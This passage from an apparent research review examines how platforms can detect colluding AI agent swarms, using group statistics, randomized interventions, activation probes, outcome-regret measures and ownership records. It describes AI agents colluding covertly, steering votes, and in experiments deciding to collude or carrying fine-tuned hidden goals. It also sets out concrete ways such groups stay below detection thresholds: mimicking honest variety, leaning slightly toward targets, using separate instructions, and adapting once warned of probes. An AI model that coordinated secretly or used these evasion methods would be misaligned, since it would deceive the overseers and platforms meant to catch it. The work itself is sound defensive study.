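The definition of the barrier applies to any detector that scores groups, including groups that steer other agents. The detection rates do not carry over, because they come from people's questions to a chatbot, and the campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no detector that worked at a usable false-alarm rate when colluders were 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, and fifty colluders among 10,000 agents are only 0.5%.

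At that share, in a population assembled from different weeks, the two-scale test found nothing. Yet the 50 colluding accounts scored above the threshold when Khilar tested them directly. The collusion was therefore detectable in principle, but the detector had failed to pick out the right accounts. If the provider already knew 30% of the colluders from other evidence, adding the accounts most closely related to them recovered at least 96% of the group. That estimate is optimistic because it used thresholds a real provider could not have set and assumed that the provider knew the group's size.

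Collusion could be harder to tell from innocent similarity among agents than among people, because many agents share a model, a template and a schedule. In one of Khilar's simulations with 100 accounts, a single tight cluster of innocent users reduced detection from 100% to zero. An agent forum could easily contain dozens of such clusters.

A platform may be able to lower its detection threshold by letting operators declare which agents they run together. It could then exclude declared groups when finding the highest innocent score. If a company openly tested a product with forty agents, the detector would no longer have to overlook forty agents doing the same in secret. This would help only if most honest operators took part, and it would not help with unconnected agents that happen to share a goal.

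### Tests by intervention

A platform can test for a connection between agents by changing something at random for some of them and checking whether others react. A shared model, schedule or news story cannot explain reactions that match these random changes, so the platform doesn't need to estimate how alike honest agents are.

Khilar describes a test for a group that a detector has already flagged. The provider slows the group's accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work. Over 12 weeks, with at least one week slowed and at least one not, there are 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules. The provider calculates how much busier the other accounts were in the slowed weeks, then repeats the calculation as if it had used each of the other schedules. If the real schedule gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/4,094.

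In simulations with no campaign, this test gave one false alarm at the 1% level in 120 runs. When the flagged group included about half the colluders, it caught every campaign that moved its slowed work to other members. Campaigns that did not move the work lost 40% of their output. But the test also gave a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with an innocent team whose members cover for each other. It takes three months and slows every honest account that the detector flagged by mistake.

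Changing what agents see is less disruptive. In a second simulation, each of the model's answers came with a suggested follow-up question, chosen at random from four equivalent ones. If an account asks a question that only another account's suggestion could have prompted, information has probably passed between them. When colluders followed 10% of the suggestions, this test detected 62% of campaigns within four weeks, but it never detected a campaign that worked from a fixed list of questions.

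A forum could adapt this by showing agent A one of four wordings of a notice, showing agent B none of them, and checking which wording B later uses. If the agents are unconnected, B would match A a quarter of the time, and the chance of eight or more matches in ten trials would be about 1 in 2,400, however similar the agents' models are. The forum would have to make sure that A had not repeated the wording in public, where B could read it.

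Like the fixed list of questions, separate instructions defeat this kind of test. If an operator privately gives each agent the same order and the agents never communicate, nothing that A sees can reach B. The test also does not distinguish secret connections from open ones. In Khilar's simulation, its flag rate was the same for the campaign as for an innocent team that shared its answers.

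## Agents that imitate the variety of an honest population

The operators of most campaigns described so far made little effort to hide them. An operator who understands detectors can make their agents differ from each other in wording, timing and whom they address as much as honest agents do, while all of them still push toward one target.

### Mimicry and the common aim

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) is the best-known warning about such groups. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, and adapt to reactions in real time. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detectors generally look for accounts that are too similar to be independent, so agents that use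 local slang and post at irregular times could evade them.

Yet the first defense Schroeder and colleagues recommend is continuous monitoring for statistically anomalous coordination. These positions are compatible if a varied group still has something in common that is harder to vary. Filippo Menczer, one of the paper's authors, argues in Salon that it does, because even when agents look different, their objectives often show in their timing, their movement through the network and the direction of their narratives. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst suggest looking for accounts whose posts differ but shift in meaning in improbably similar ways. Neither essay gives error rates for such methods.

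The fox8 botnet fits Menczer's argument. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) reports that its bots often linked to the same domains, used similar hashtags and interacted with each other. The operator had built it to amplify particular websites, so removing the shared links would have defeated the botnet's purpose. But the paper warns that these signals may not reveal other botnets.

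The Telegram campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis built show which traces an operator can easily remove. Their synchrony detector had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but only 0.42 to 0.54 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. A detector of shared links worked perfectly when the posts carried a link and was useless when they didn't. The campaigns could drop the link and the schedule and still spread the story, but they couldn't drop the story itself. As described earlier, embeddings found it reliably until the channels gave up three quarters of their posts about it, going from four a day to one. A common aim therefore leaves a trace only in behavior that the aim requires, and a group can weaken that trace by acting less often.

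Detectors that try to tell bots from people have already lost accuracy against language-model botnets. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that graph neural networks scored 73% to 90% on the BotSim-24 botnet and 60% to 77% on the newer GraphMind botnet. A text detector scored about 50% on both, which is roughly what guessing would score on GraphMind, where half the accounts are bots. The two datasets may contain different shares of bots, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

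### Behavior that no test can tell apart

No detector can tell a colluding group from an honest one if their public behavior has exactly the same probability distribution. Khilar calls this condition law matching, where "law" means probability distribution. Both groups are then equally likely to produce any given record, so any test of that record must flag them equally often, even with a better algorithm or a longer record. A detector that flags 1% of honest groups will also flag 1% of colluding ones, and its AUROC will be 0.5.

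The same reasoning gives the earlier limit of α/π for a campaign that behaves like an occasional innocent group, because a week with the campaign looks like an ordinary week in which that group appeared.

Coordinated agents that imitate an honest population have to match its joint behavior, which is much harder than making each agent look normal. Suppose that 20 agents each vote yes half the time, as honest agents do, but always vote alike. Each voting record would look normal on its own, but comparing the records would make the coordination obvious.

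The simplest way to match honest behavior is to use the behavior of real people. Khilar describes an attacker, reported by the AI company Anthropic, that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days. If each account's traffic looks like that of the customers behind it, no test of the requests can expose the accounts. Khilar did not test this case, and notes that mixing several customers' requests in one account might leave a trace. Influence campaigns can similarly deliver centrally shaped AI content through real people's accounts, which Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda.

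Trying to steer votes limits how closely a colluding group can match an honest population, because the result of each vote is part of the public record. Suppose the analyst knows which option the group wants to win. If the whole record has the same distribution as it would without collusion, that option wins only as often as it would have anyway.

That argument fails if the analyst doesn't know which outcome the operator wants. Twenty fair coin tosses usually produce a majority, with an average margin of about 3.5 between heads and tails. A group of 20 agents can reproduce that spread while its larger side always matches what the operator wants. If the operator's wishes look random from vote to vote, the votes look like honest coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know those wishes. An analyst who learns them can see the pattern, because an honest group of 20 would side against the operator in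 about 41% of votes, and the chance that it would never do so in ten votes is about 1 in 200.

### Trading influence for concealment

Suppose that honest agents split evenly on a series of votes, and that one agent backs a known target 55% of the time. After *n* votes it has cast an average of 0.05*n* more votes for the target than an honest agent would. The standard deviation from chance is 0.5√n, so the agent stands out by

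0.05n / (0.5√n) = 0.1√n standard deviations

This reaches three after 900 votes, or in general after 2.25/d² votes for an agent that leans toward the target by a fraction *d*. The last column below assumes that 20 such agents vote among 1,000.

| Support for the target | Votes needed to stand out | Extra votes for the target by then | Chance that the target wins a given vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 4.5 | 74% |
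| 60% | 225 | 22.5 | 55% |
| 55% | 900 | 45 | 52.5% |
| 52.5% | 3,600 | 90 | 51.3% |

Halving the agent's lean halves its influence on each vote but quadruples the number of votes the analyst needs to detect it. An agent that leans only slightly can therefore cast more extra votes in total before it stands out, although it changes few results. The number of extra votes it can hide grows with the square root of the total number of votes it casts.

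Khilar derives the same square-root law for questions to an AI model. Over *n* questions, an attacker can hide only about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

useful questions beyond those that ordinary users would ask, where *p* is the share of ordinary questions that are useful to the attacker and α is the false-alarm rate. With *p* at 1.48%, α at 1% and 1,640 questions a week, this comes to about 51 extra questions in 12 weeks. The limit assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch.

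A group that cares about only one decision doesn't face this trade-off. It can vote honestly for months and then vote together once for its target, which in the example gives it a 74% chance of winning. Among roughly 500 supporters, 20 colluders with honest histories would not stand out.

### Finding twenty agents among a thousand

An analyst who already suspects a particular group of 20 agents, each leaning 55% toward the target, can pool their votes. The group then stands out after 900 votes in total, or 45 per agent.

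Without a suspected group, the analyst has to consider about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20 among 1,000 agents, and some honest groups will look very suspicious by chance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one honest group is flagged is no greater than the number of groups times the chance for each. To keep that product below 5%, the test can flag a group only if it stands out by 13.8 standard deviations, which takes about 950 votes per agent. A single agent stands out by three standard deviations after 900 votes, so the search cancels the benefit of pooling votes across a group.

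Having a list of candidate groups from other evidence makes a large difference. All figures in the table are for a 5% total chance of a false alarm. In the last column, honest agents' support for the target varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, instead of being exactly neutral for every agent.

| Candidate groups | Standard deviations required | Votes per agent if honest agents are neutral | Votes per agent if their leanings vary |
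|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 48 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 76 | About 310 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 142 | Never enough |
| Every possible group | 13.8 | About 950 | Never enough |

"Never enough" appears because more votes reduce the noise in each agent's record but not the real differences between honest agents. Even with unlimited votes, a lean of five points is only one standard deviation for a single agent, and at most √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations for the average of 20 agents. An analyst who can't narrow the search therefore cannot expect to find the group from its average lean.

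The union bound is conservative because many of the groups share members. If honest agents are neutral, the most suspicious group is the 20 agents that backed the target most often. Among 1,000 honest agents, that group's total support for the target would typically be about 10.8 standard deviations above the mean. A group of colluders would reach that level after about 590 votes each, which is still 13 times as many as a known group needs.

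Candidate groups could come from registration dates, shared schedules or ownership records. They can't come from the votes being tested, because picking the 20 most biased agents and then testing their bias would guarantee a suspicious result. A candidate group also doesn't have to include every member of the campaign. In Khilar's data, described earlier, knowing 30% of a campaign's accounts was enough to find nearly all the others.

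### When members act together

These calculations assume that each colluder leans toward the target independently. Suppose instead that the 20 agents vote at random in nine votes out of ten and all back the target in the other one. Each agent still backs the target 55% of the time, and the target's average chance of winning is almost the same as before, but the group can now choose which votes to influence.

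That control makes the agents' votes correlated. Twenty honest agents would all back the target together about once in a million votes, so a known group is detectable the first time it acts, after about ten votes per agent instead of 45.

Correlation also helps detection when nobody already suspects the group. Suppose the group acts together on ten of 100 votes. The chance that any 20 of 1,000 honest agents all back the target on the same ten votes out of 100 is below 1 in 250,000. In principle, 100 votes are therefore enough to identify the group, compared with about 950 when its members lean independently, but no program could check every group and every set of votes.

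Comparing pairs is practical and works even if the analyst doesn't know the target. Two members that act together on every tenth vote agree 55% of the time, and finding their group takes roughly 280 votes per agent under the rule for fast detection that Iannucci and colleagues derived. Two members with independent leans agree 50.5% of the time, and finding their group takes roughly 28,000 votes per agent under the same rule. Menczer's common trace is strong if the members act together, but it can be very weak if each makes its own small contribution.

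### What concealment cost in an experiment

Khilar measured how much of the benefit of training an attacker lost by blending in. In each campaign, the attacker trained a small model on the answers it had collected, then tested it on 400 school math problems. Training on 3,000 undisguised math questions and answers raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. When half the questions were ordinary, the gain fell by 27%. The campaign that Khilar's theory predicted would be hardest to detect raised the score by only 2.2 points. The best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% of the undisguised gain.

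The disadvantage arose because too few questions were both useful and typical of real users. An attacker that forwards its customers' questions doesn't have this shortage. The results are also fragile, since they come from one small model, one set of problems and two training runs. A gain of 2.2 points is only about nine problems.

Concealment did not reduce effectiveness when the trained model already had the necessary skill and needed to learn only the answer format. A few examples were enough, and ordinary-looking questions worked as well as others. Steering is similarly easy when honest agents already lean toward the target, as in the naming game's switch from a weak convention to a strong one. A group that needs to give only a small push can look honest and still succeed.

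A group can pose as honest enthusiasts instead of diluting its behavior. An agent that always praises one product isn't suspicious if many unconnected agents do the same, but the false enthusiasts increase the total, which can expose the group. Khilar calculates that if 0.25% of 100,000 accounts normally belong to a certain type, only about 14 false members can join over 12 weeks without detection. That assumes the share of honest accounts of that type stays constant, but a news story or a product launch could easily add more than 14 honest enthusiasts.

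### Defenses that an adaptive group has to meet

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make manipulation more complex, more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but they don't expect technical defenses to stop every swarm.

Combining signals forces a group to imitate honest agents in several ways at once. Two independent signals of two standard deviations each combine to about 2.8 standard deviations. But agents' signals are often not independent, because a shared model can affect both wording and votes. An analyst who ignores this will overstate the evidence. If three independent detectors each flag 1% of honest agents, accepting a flag from any one of them raises the false positive rate to about 3%. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest adding account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence, which might also separate colluders from the agents they have persuaded.

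Longer observation helps as long as some difference remains. Khilar gives the average time that the best sequential test, which updates its evidence after every observation, needs to detect a campaign:

time ≈ ln(1/α) / D

*D* measures how much evidence each observation provides on average. For the agent that backs its target 55% of the time, *D* is about 0.005 per vote, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 920 votes. If the agent backs its target only 52.5% of the time, *D* falls to a quarter of that value and the test needs four times as many votes.

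Watching for longer also creates more opportunities for false alarms. On Khilar's later data, a detector with a weekly threshold of 1% raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of runs without a campaign. A test designed to keep the total risk at 1% over any period avoids this, but it took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. An operator can also discard accounts before they build a long record. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports that X suspended 80% of the accounts spreading a Russian campaign's material about the 2026 midterms, but new accounts appeared afterward. A swarm that depends on persistent, trusted identities loses trust when it replaces accounts, because the history that an analyst could examine is also what earned that trust.

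Retraining keeps a detector from becoming outdated like Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT existed and failed to recognize the fox8 bots. Simulations can supply examples of future tactics, and both Schroeder and colleagues and Marcus and colleagues recommend testing defenses against simulated swarms. But a detector trained on simulated posts may learn to recognize the simulation itself. A simple classifier distinguished the posts in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation from real posts by the same channels with an AUROC of 0.96. A group can also corrupt retraining by growing slowly until its behavior becomes part of the baseline. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older baselines and checking how far the thresholds have drifted.

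Secret or changing tests make it harder to prepare for a particular detector. When Khilar's simulated attacker arranged its questions to defeat a known test, detection fell from 80% to 31%. Suppose a platform has ten tests and secretly runs three at random each week. A group that would fail only one of them has a 30% chance of facing that test in any given week, and a 97% chance of facing it at least once in ten weeks. Secrecy conflicts with the public audits that Schroeder and colleagues want, because outsiders can't judge the fairness of a test they know nothing about. A platform could publish its methods and error rates while keeping the weekly selection secret. Changing the tests can't expose a group that matches honest behavior on all of them.

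Raising the cost of each account makes concealment more expensive even if detection doesn't improve, because concealment takes many accounts. Suppose a group wants to add an average of one vote for its target in each round of voting. It can use 20 agents that each lean toward the target by five percentage points, or 100 that each lean by one. Even an analyst who knows the members needs 225 votes per agent to detect the larger group, compared with 45 for the smaller one. If each account costs $10, the larger group costs $800 more.

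Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees, cryptographic credentials and periodic checks that an account hasn't changed hands. They want verified users to be able to post anonymously, because real-name rules could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They also warn that many people lack identity documents and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. On a forum for agents, where proof of being human would make no sense, the equivalent would be a credential for each operator and a limit on how many agents one operator can run without declaring them.

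### Evidence from real campaigns

Researchers disagree about how close real campaigns have come to such swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. The paper describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use models to write content, and at the second, they direct many artificial personas. At the third, agents adapt the campaign with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise its intermediate goals. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms.

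Menczer, by contrast, writes in Salon that his team's evidence suggests swarm tactics are already in use. Marcus and colleagues point to a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 X accounts that the US Justice Department said it had disrupted in July 2024. They also cite documents describing GoLaxy, a system that combines data collection, profiling and AI personas. Both examples show artificial personas being used or developed at scale, but not agents coordinating a campaign without close human direction.

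Campaigns that investigators found before the 2026 US midterm elections mostly left familiar traces. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes a new account posting fake videos, which 15 suspected bots immediately shared. Three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos about 12 hours later. In the Russian campaign UA.News describes, some posts gained up to 200,000 views in an hour, then abruptly stopped gaining any. One had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

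In a third investigation, the monitoring company Cyabra classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that Cyabra's signs of coordination included simultaneous posts and identical talking points, and that people ran some of the fake accounts. These are Cyabra's own classifications, so they don't establish how many of the accounts belonged to hidden groups.

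Other attackers have been just as careless. Khilar cites a campaign that sent more than 151 million requests through over 3,500 accounts in three months to copy an AI model. Anthropic connected the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

These cases show that many operators still don't try to imitate honest variety. They are weak evidence that no operator does, because investigators found them through traces that a careful group would remove.

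## Evidence that public behavior does not contain

A coordinated group of agents can post just as honest agents would and still leave evidence elsewhere. Investigators may be able to record the internal computation of the models the agents run on, examine how the agents' choices affected the outcome of a shared task, or find out who registered their accounts. Social-media researchers rarely have evidence of this kind about people.

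Access to this evidence depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organization governs every agent. In the second, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, which is closest to an open agent forum, agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. The table shows who could usually obtain each kind of evidence.

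| Evidence | One organization | Several organizations, agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | The organization, if it runs the models itself | Each organization, for the models it runs | Whoever runs each agent's model |
| Effect on a shared task | The organization | All parties, if they agree on the goal | Usually nobody, because there is no common goal |
| Ownership | The organization | Whoever keeps the register of members | The platform, in part |
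| Messages | The organization, for channels it knows about | Whoever runs the shared channels | The platform, for messages sent through it |

In an open environment, if a colluding operator runs a model on its own computers, only that operator can record the model's activations.

### How a probe scores an agent

A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the model's words. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied such probes to collusion and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them.

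In NARCBench's core task, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and each scenario runs once with collusion and once without. In the colluding version, two agents first agree in a private channel to steer the vote toward a worse option, then join the public discussion.

The researchers train the probe on the activations of colluding and honest agents. Logistic regression finds a list of weights *d* that best separates the two groups, and a new agent's score is

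s = Σ zᵢdᵢ

where zᵢ is the agent's activation number *i*, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A high score means that the agent's activations resemble a colluder's.

The monitor then combines the four scores into one verdict on the committee. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a committee with exactly two colluders. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the Deception Split and the scores' average, range and variance into a second classifier.

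The other two methods use the full activations. Activation Alignment averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents, since colluders may process the same discussion differently from the other agents. Sorted Concatenation joins the four agents' activations in order of their scores, compresses the result and classifies it.

### Searching for a group of unknown size

A real monitor doesn't know how many agents are colluding. A scan statistic deals with this by comparing many possible groups and reporting the one that stands out most. Statisticians first used the idea to search maps for unusual regions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted it to agents' probe scores. For each possible group *C*, their first version computes

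S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The denominator allows for the fact that the average of a small group varies more by chance.

Suppose three committees have the scores below. The first has two colluders and the second has three. The third has none, but all its members score high because they received an innocent private briefing.

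| Scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Highest S(C) | Group it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2.7, 0.2, −0.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | First two |
| 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 0 | 3.0 | 1.55 | 2.5 | First three |
| 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | First two |

Peak Suspicion can't distinguish the honest committee from the others. Deception Split can, but it loses about half its value when a third agent colludes. The scan keeps most of its value and identifies the right agents in both colluding committees.

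The search is fast because the most suspicious group of any given size consists of the highest-scoring agents. In a committee of eight, the monitor has to compare seven groups instead of 254.

This version would not work on a large forum. If 1,000 honest agents have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the group that stands out most is typically the top half of the population, with an S(C) of about 25. Twenty colluders who score three standard deviations above everyone else reach only about 13.

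Mohsin and Rahman's second version handles this case better. It adds up the agents' positive log-likelihood ratios for collusion. If honest scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, an agent with score *x* has a log-likelihood ratio of 3x − 4.5.

For 1,000 honest agents, the total averages about 88, with a standard deviation of 14. Replacing 20 of them with colluders raises the total to about 178, so the monitor would almost certainly detect that a group exists. But it would flag about 65 honest agents along with 19 of the 20 colluders. Using the monitor also requires knowing in advance how colluders score.

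### High scores and a missing comparison

Rose and colleagues report that probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on NARCBench's core task for all four models they tested. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two other kinds of collusion.

In one case, blackjack, an agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few labeled examples, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

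The other covers six kinds of hidden sabotage or manipulation, including approving bad code and slanting the news. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman point out that these tests have at most 36 honest runs, so a threshold meets the 1% limit only if it flags none of them. Even with 36 honest runs, such a threshold could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

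NARCBench scores each discussion after the vote, when the outcome is already in the data, so a method could score highly on the core task without detecting a decision to collude. In their own committee experiments, Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion but detects nothing before the vote.

The second feature is the instruction to collude, which every colluder in NARCBench has received and no honest agent has. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not tell whether an agent had decided to follow it.

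### Agents that refuse to collude

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that receive the instruction but refuse to follow it. They reused NARCBench's 50 scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. The agents discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote for either a fair option, which the evidence supports, or a target option.

In each of 1,000 collusion attempts, at least one agent receives a private instruction to steer the committee toward the target without anyone noticing. The instruction arrives in one of the first three rounds. At least one member of each committee stays honest, and colluders share a private channel if there are two or more of them. The monitor can record public messages and activations but has no access to the instructions or the private channel.

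Another 300 discussions include refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part. They refuse in 681 of their 706 private messages. The researchers count these discussions as honest, along with those of ordinary committees, committees whose members use a private channel for an innocent purpose, and committees in which the case for the target is public, for a total of 1,900 honest discussions.

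They scored every attempt before the vote, using scenarios and instruction wordings that were not in the probe's training data. The published NARCBench method, retrained on the new data, could not separate colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about chance, and it caught 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

AcMAS, another published detector, had the same problem. It flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

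The researchers then trained their own probe with refusers and the other honest agents as negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts. But the refusers' prompts contain the note about refusing, so the probe could be detecting the note. To check, the researchers ran the agents' replies through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private messages, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

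Deleting text also makes the probe's inputs unlike its training data, which could explain part of the drop. But a comparison without deletion supports the same conclusion. When colluders had received the instruction but neither agreed to it in private nor voted for the target, the probe still flagged 59% of the attempts. It flagged 90% of attempts in which they acted, and 5% of the discussions with refusers. After deletion, somewhat more separation remained in tests with a code-review task and two other models, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

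A probe trained on agents' own choices did better on this test. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them that joining was their own decision. By a broad definition, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because all the agents had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused could not rely on the instruction.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers as negatives | Probe trained on free choices |
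|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice, joined against refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

An AUROC of 0.73 is evidence that the activations reflect the decision as well as the instruction, but it is too low for a practical monitor, particularly where colluders are rare. The 45% comes from a version of the probe trained with additional honest examples. Without them, the probe caught 19%, and adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. Its worst false alarms were honest agents coordinating in private, so it may partly detect private agreement of any kind.

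The scan results need the same caution. The first version of the scan identified exactly the colluders before the vote, but it used scores from the probe trained with refusers, and those scores mostly reflect who received the instruction. In live use, a monitor based on that probe caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived.

Such an alarm is still useful if the monitor cannot read the instruction, for example because an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input. A company that hosts the model can often read the prompt, which may expose the plan without a probe, although a simple classifier based on the words in the prompts caught only 49% of attempts.

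With the threshold unchanged, recall fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned all agents about the probe, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers did not train agents against the probe, which would be a harder test.

### Goals without an instruction

An operator can also train a goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentions it. Mohsin and Rahman did this by removing the instruction from the replies of colluders that had acted, then fine-tuning a model on those replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the replies of honest agents that coordinated in private. They then gave all agents the same honest prompt.

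In a pilot, agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents on the comparison model and the original model never did. The probe trained with refusers separated the implanted agents from those on the comparison model with an AUROC of 0.995. It reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, so public arguments alone do not explain the separation.

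Those scores measure ranking, and the alarm threshold did not keep its low false alarm rate in this test. The threshold set for 1% false alarms on the original task caught every implanted group, but it also flagged 21% of groups on the comparison model and 28% on the original model. The free-choice probe had no false alarms but caught only 14% of implanted groups.

The result may also depend on how the researchers created the goal. Both the probe and the implanted model learned from colluders' replies, so the probe could be detecting a style that the model learned from those replies. The test covers only ten scenarios and one fine-tuned model.

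Collusion is even harder to detect when agents were not instructed or trained to collude. Rose and colleagues used an environment in which two agents review each other's work, but a bug prevents them from exchanging enough text to check it properly. Some agents approve the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusion, though it is unclear whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. Three of the five detection methods performed at chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

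The agents' text does not always help detect collusion in such cases. A language-model judge found explicit reasoning about collusion in only two of those 229 rounds. But on previously released examples of unprompted collusion that the agents discussed openly, a classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe got 0.50.

### What the public discussion leaves out

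A probe may outperform a text monitor because it uses better evidence or because the text monitor is poor. To separate these possibilities, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each public message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. They used its performance to estimate the best detection possible from public positions. Before the vote, the classifier caught 5% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

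In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The classifier caught none of these, while the probe trained with refusers caught 77%. The classifier caught only about 12% of the remaining attempts, because honest agents sometimes argue for the target too.

Most silent attempts failed. The researchers count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target, whatever the committee decides. Based on their reported percentages, about 14% of silent attempts succeeded, compared with about 78% of those in which a colluder argued for the target. Many silent attempts may therefore involve agents that only partly followed their instructions, which would make them a poor model of a determined group that keeps quiet.

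Agents can avoid notice without staying silent in public. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some agents can recognize partners in public conversation and that monitors often miss it.

### Collusion measured by its effect

Outcomes offer evidence that needs no access to a model's activations. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure how much a group harms a task that all the agents are supposed to do together. Their framework requires a formula that scores every combination of the agents' choices. A group's choices count as collusive if they lower the joint score by at least a chosen amount:

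best joint score − joint score with the group's choices ≥ Δ

Since the best possible score is often unknown, an auditor can use the result that the same agents produce without collusion.

A second measure asks who benefits. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the group

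Suppose that four agents divide up software tasks and normally score 40 together. When A and B collude, the total falls by 6 to 34. By switching tasks, A and B could each have gained one more point, C three, and D five. The coalition advantage is the average gain C and D missed minus the average gain A and B missed, or 4 − 1 = 3.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model rate the agents' conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Comparing the conversations with the agents' choices shows whether the agents act as they say they will. In what the researchers call "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but often make ordinary choices. In hidden collusion, their choices favor the group although their conversation looks innocent. A monitor that reads only messages would flag the first and miss the second.

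The main experiment gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. The group's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the conversation rating rose by at least one point in only two. When the researchers told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models.

The count for uninstructed agents is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel had no effect, at least 11 of 19 models would still show an increase by chance about a third of the time. The channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, even if they do not wish to harm anyone, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. The count for instructed agents is much stronger evidence, since at least 15 increases would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

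A group can also benefit without visibly harming the shared task. In a simulated hospital system, some colluders had instructions to help themselves while keeping the overall result unchanged. When the colluding group included the agent that controlled shared resources, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to runs without collusion. An auditor who checked only the overall result would have missed the group, even though it usually gained an advantage.

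Steering can also change beliefs more than it changes results. In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague's availability. Belief in the claim grew roughly with the number of agents repeating it, while the quality of the final schedule changed less.

These measures work only if the auditor already knows which agents belong to the group. An auditor who doesn't could apply a scan statistic to the agents' regrets, but the scan would also pick out honest agents with easier tasks. The approach also needs an agreed objective, which a software team has but a forum where agents argue about politics does not.

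### Ownership records

An operator can coordinate agents by instructing each one separately, so the agents never need to communicate with each other. Ownership records can still show that they share an owner. The leaked Moltbook data described earlier tied about 1.5 million agent accounts to 17,000 people. Treating each owner's agents as a candidate group leaves far fewer groups to test than all possible combinations of agents.

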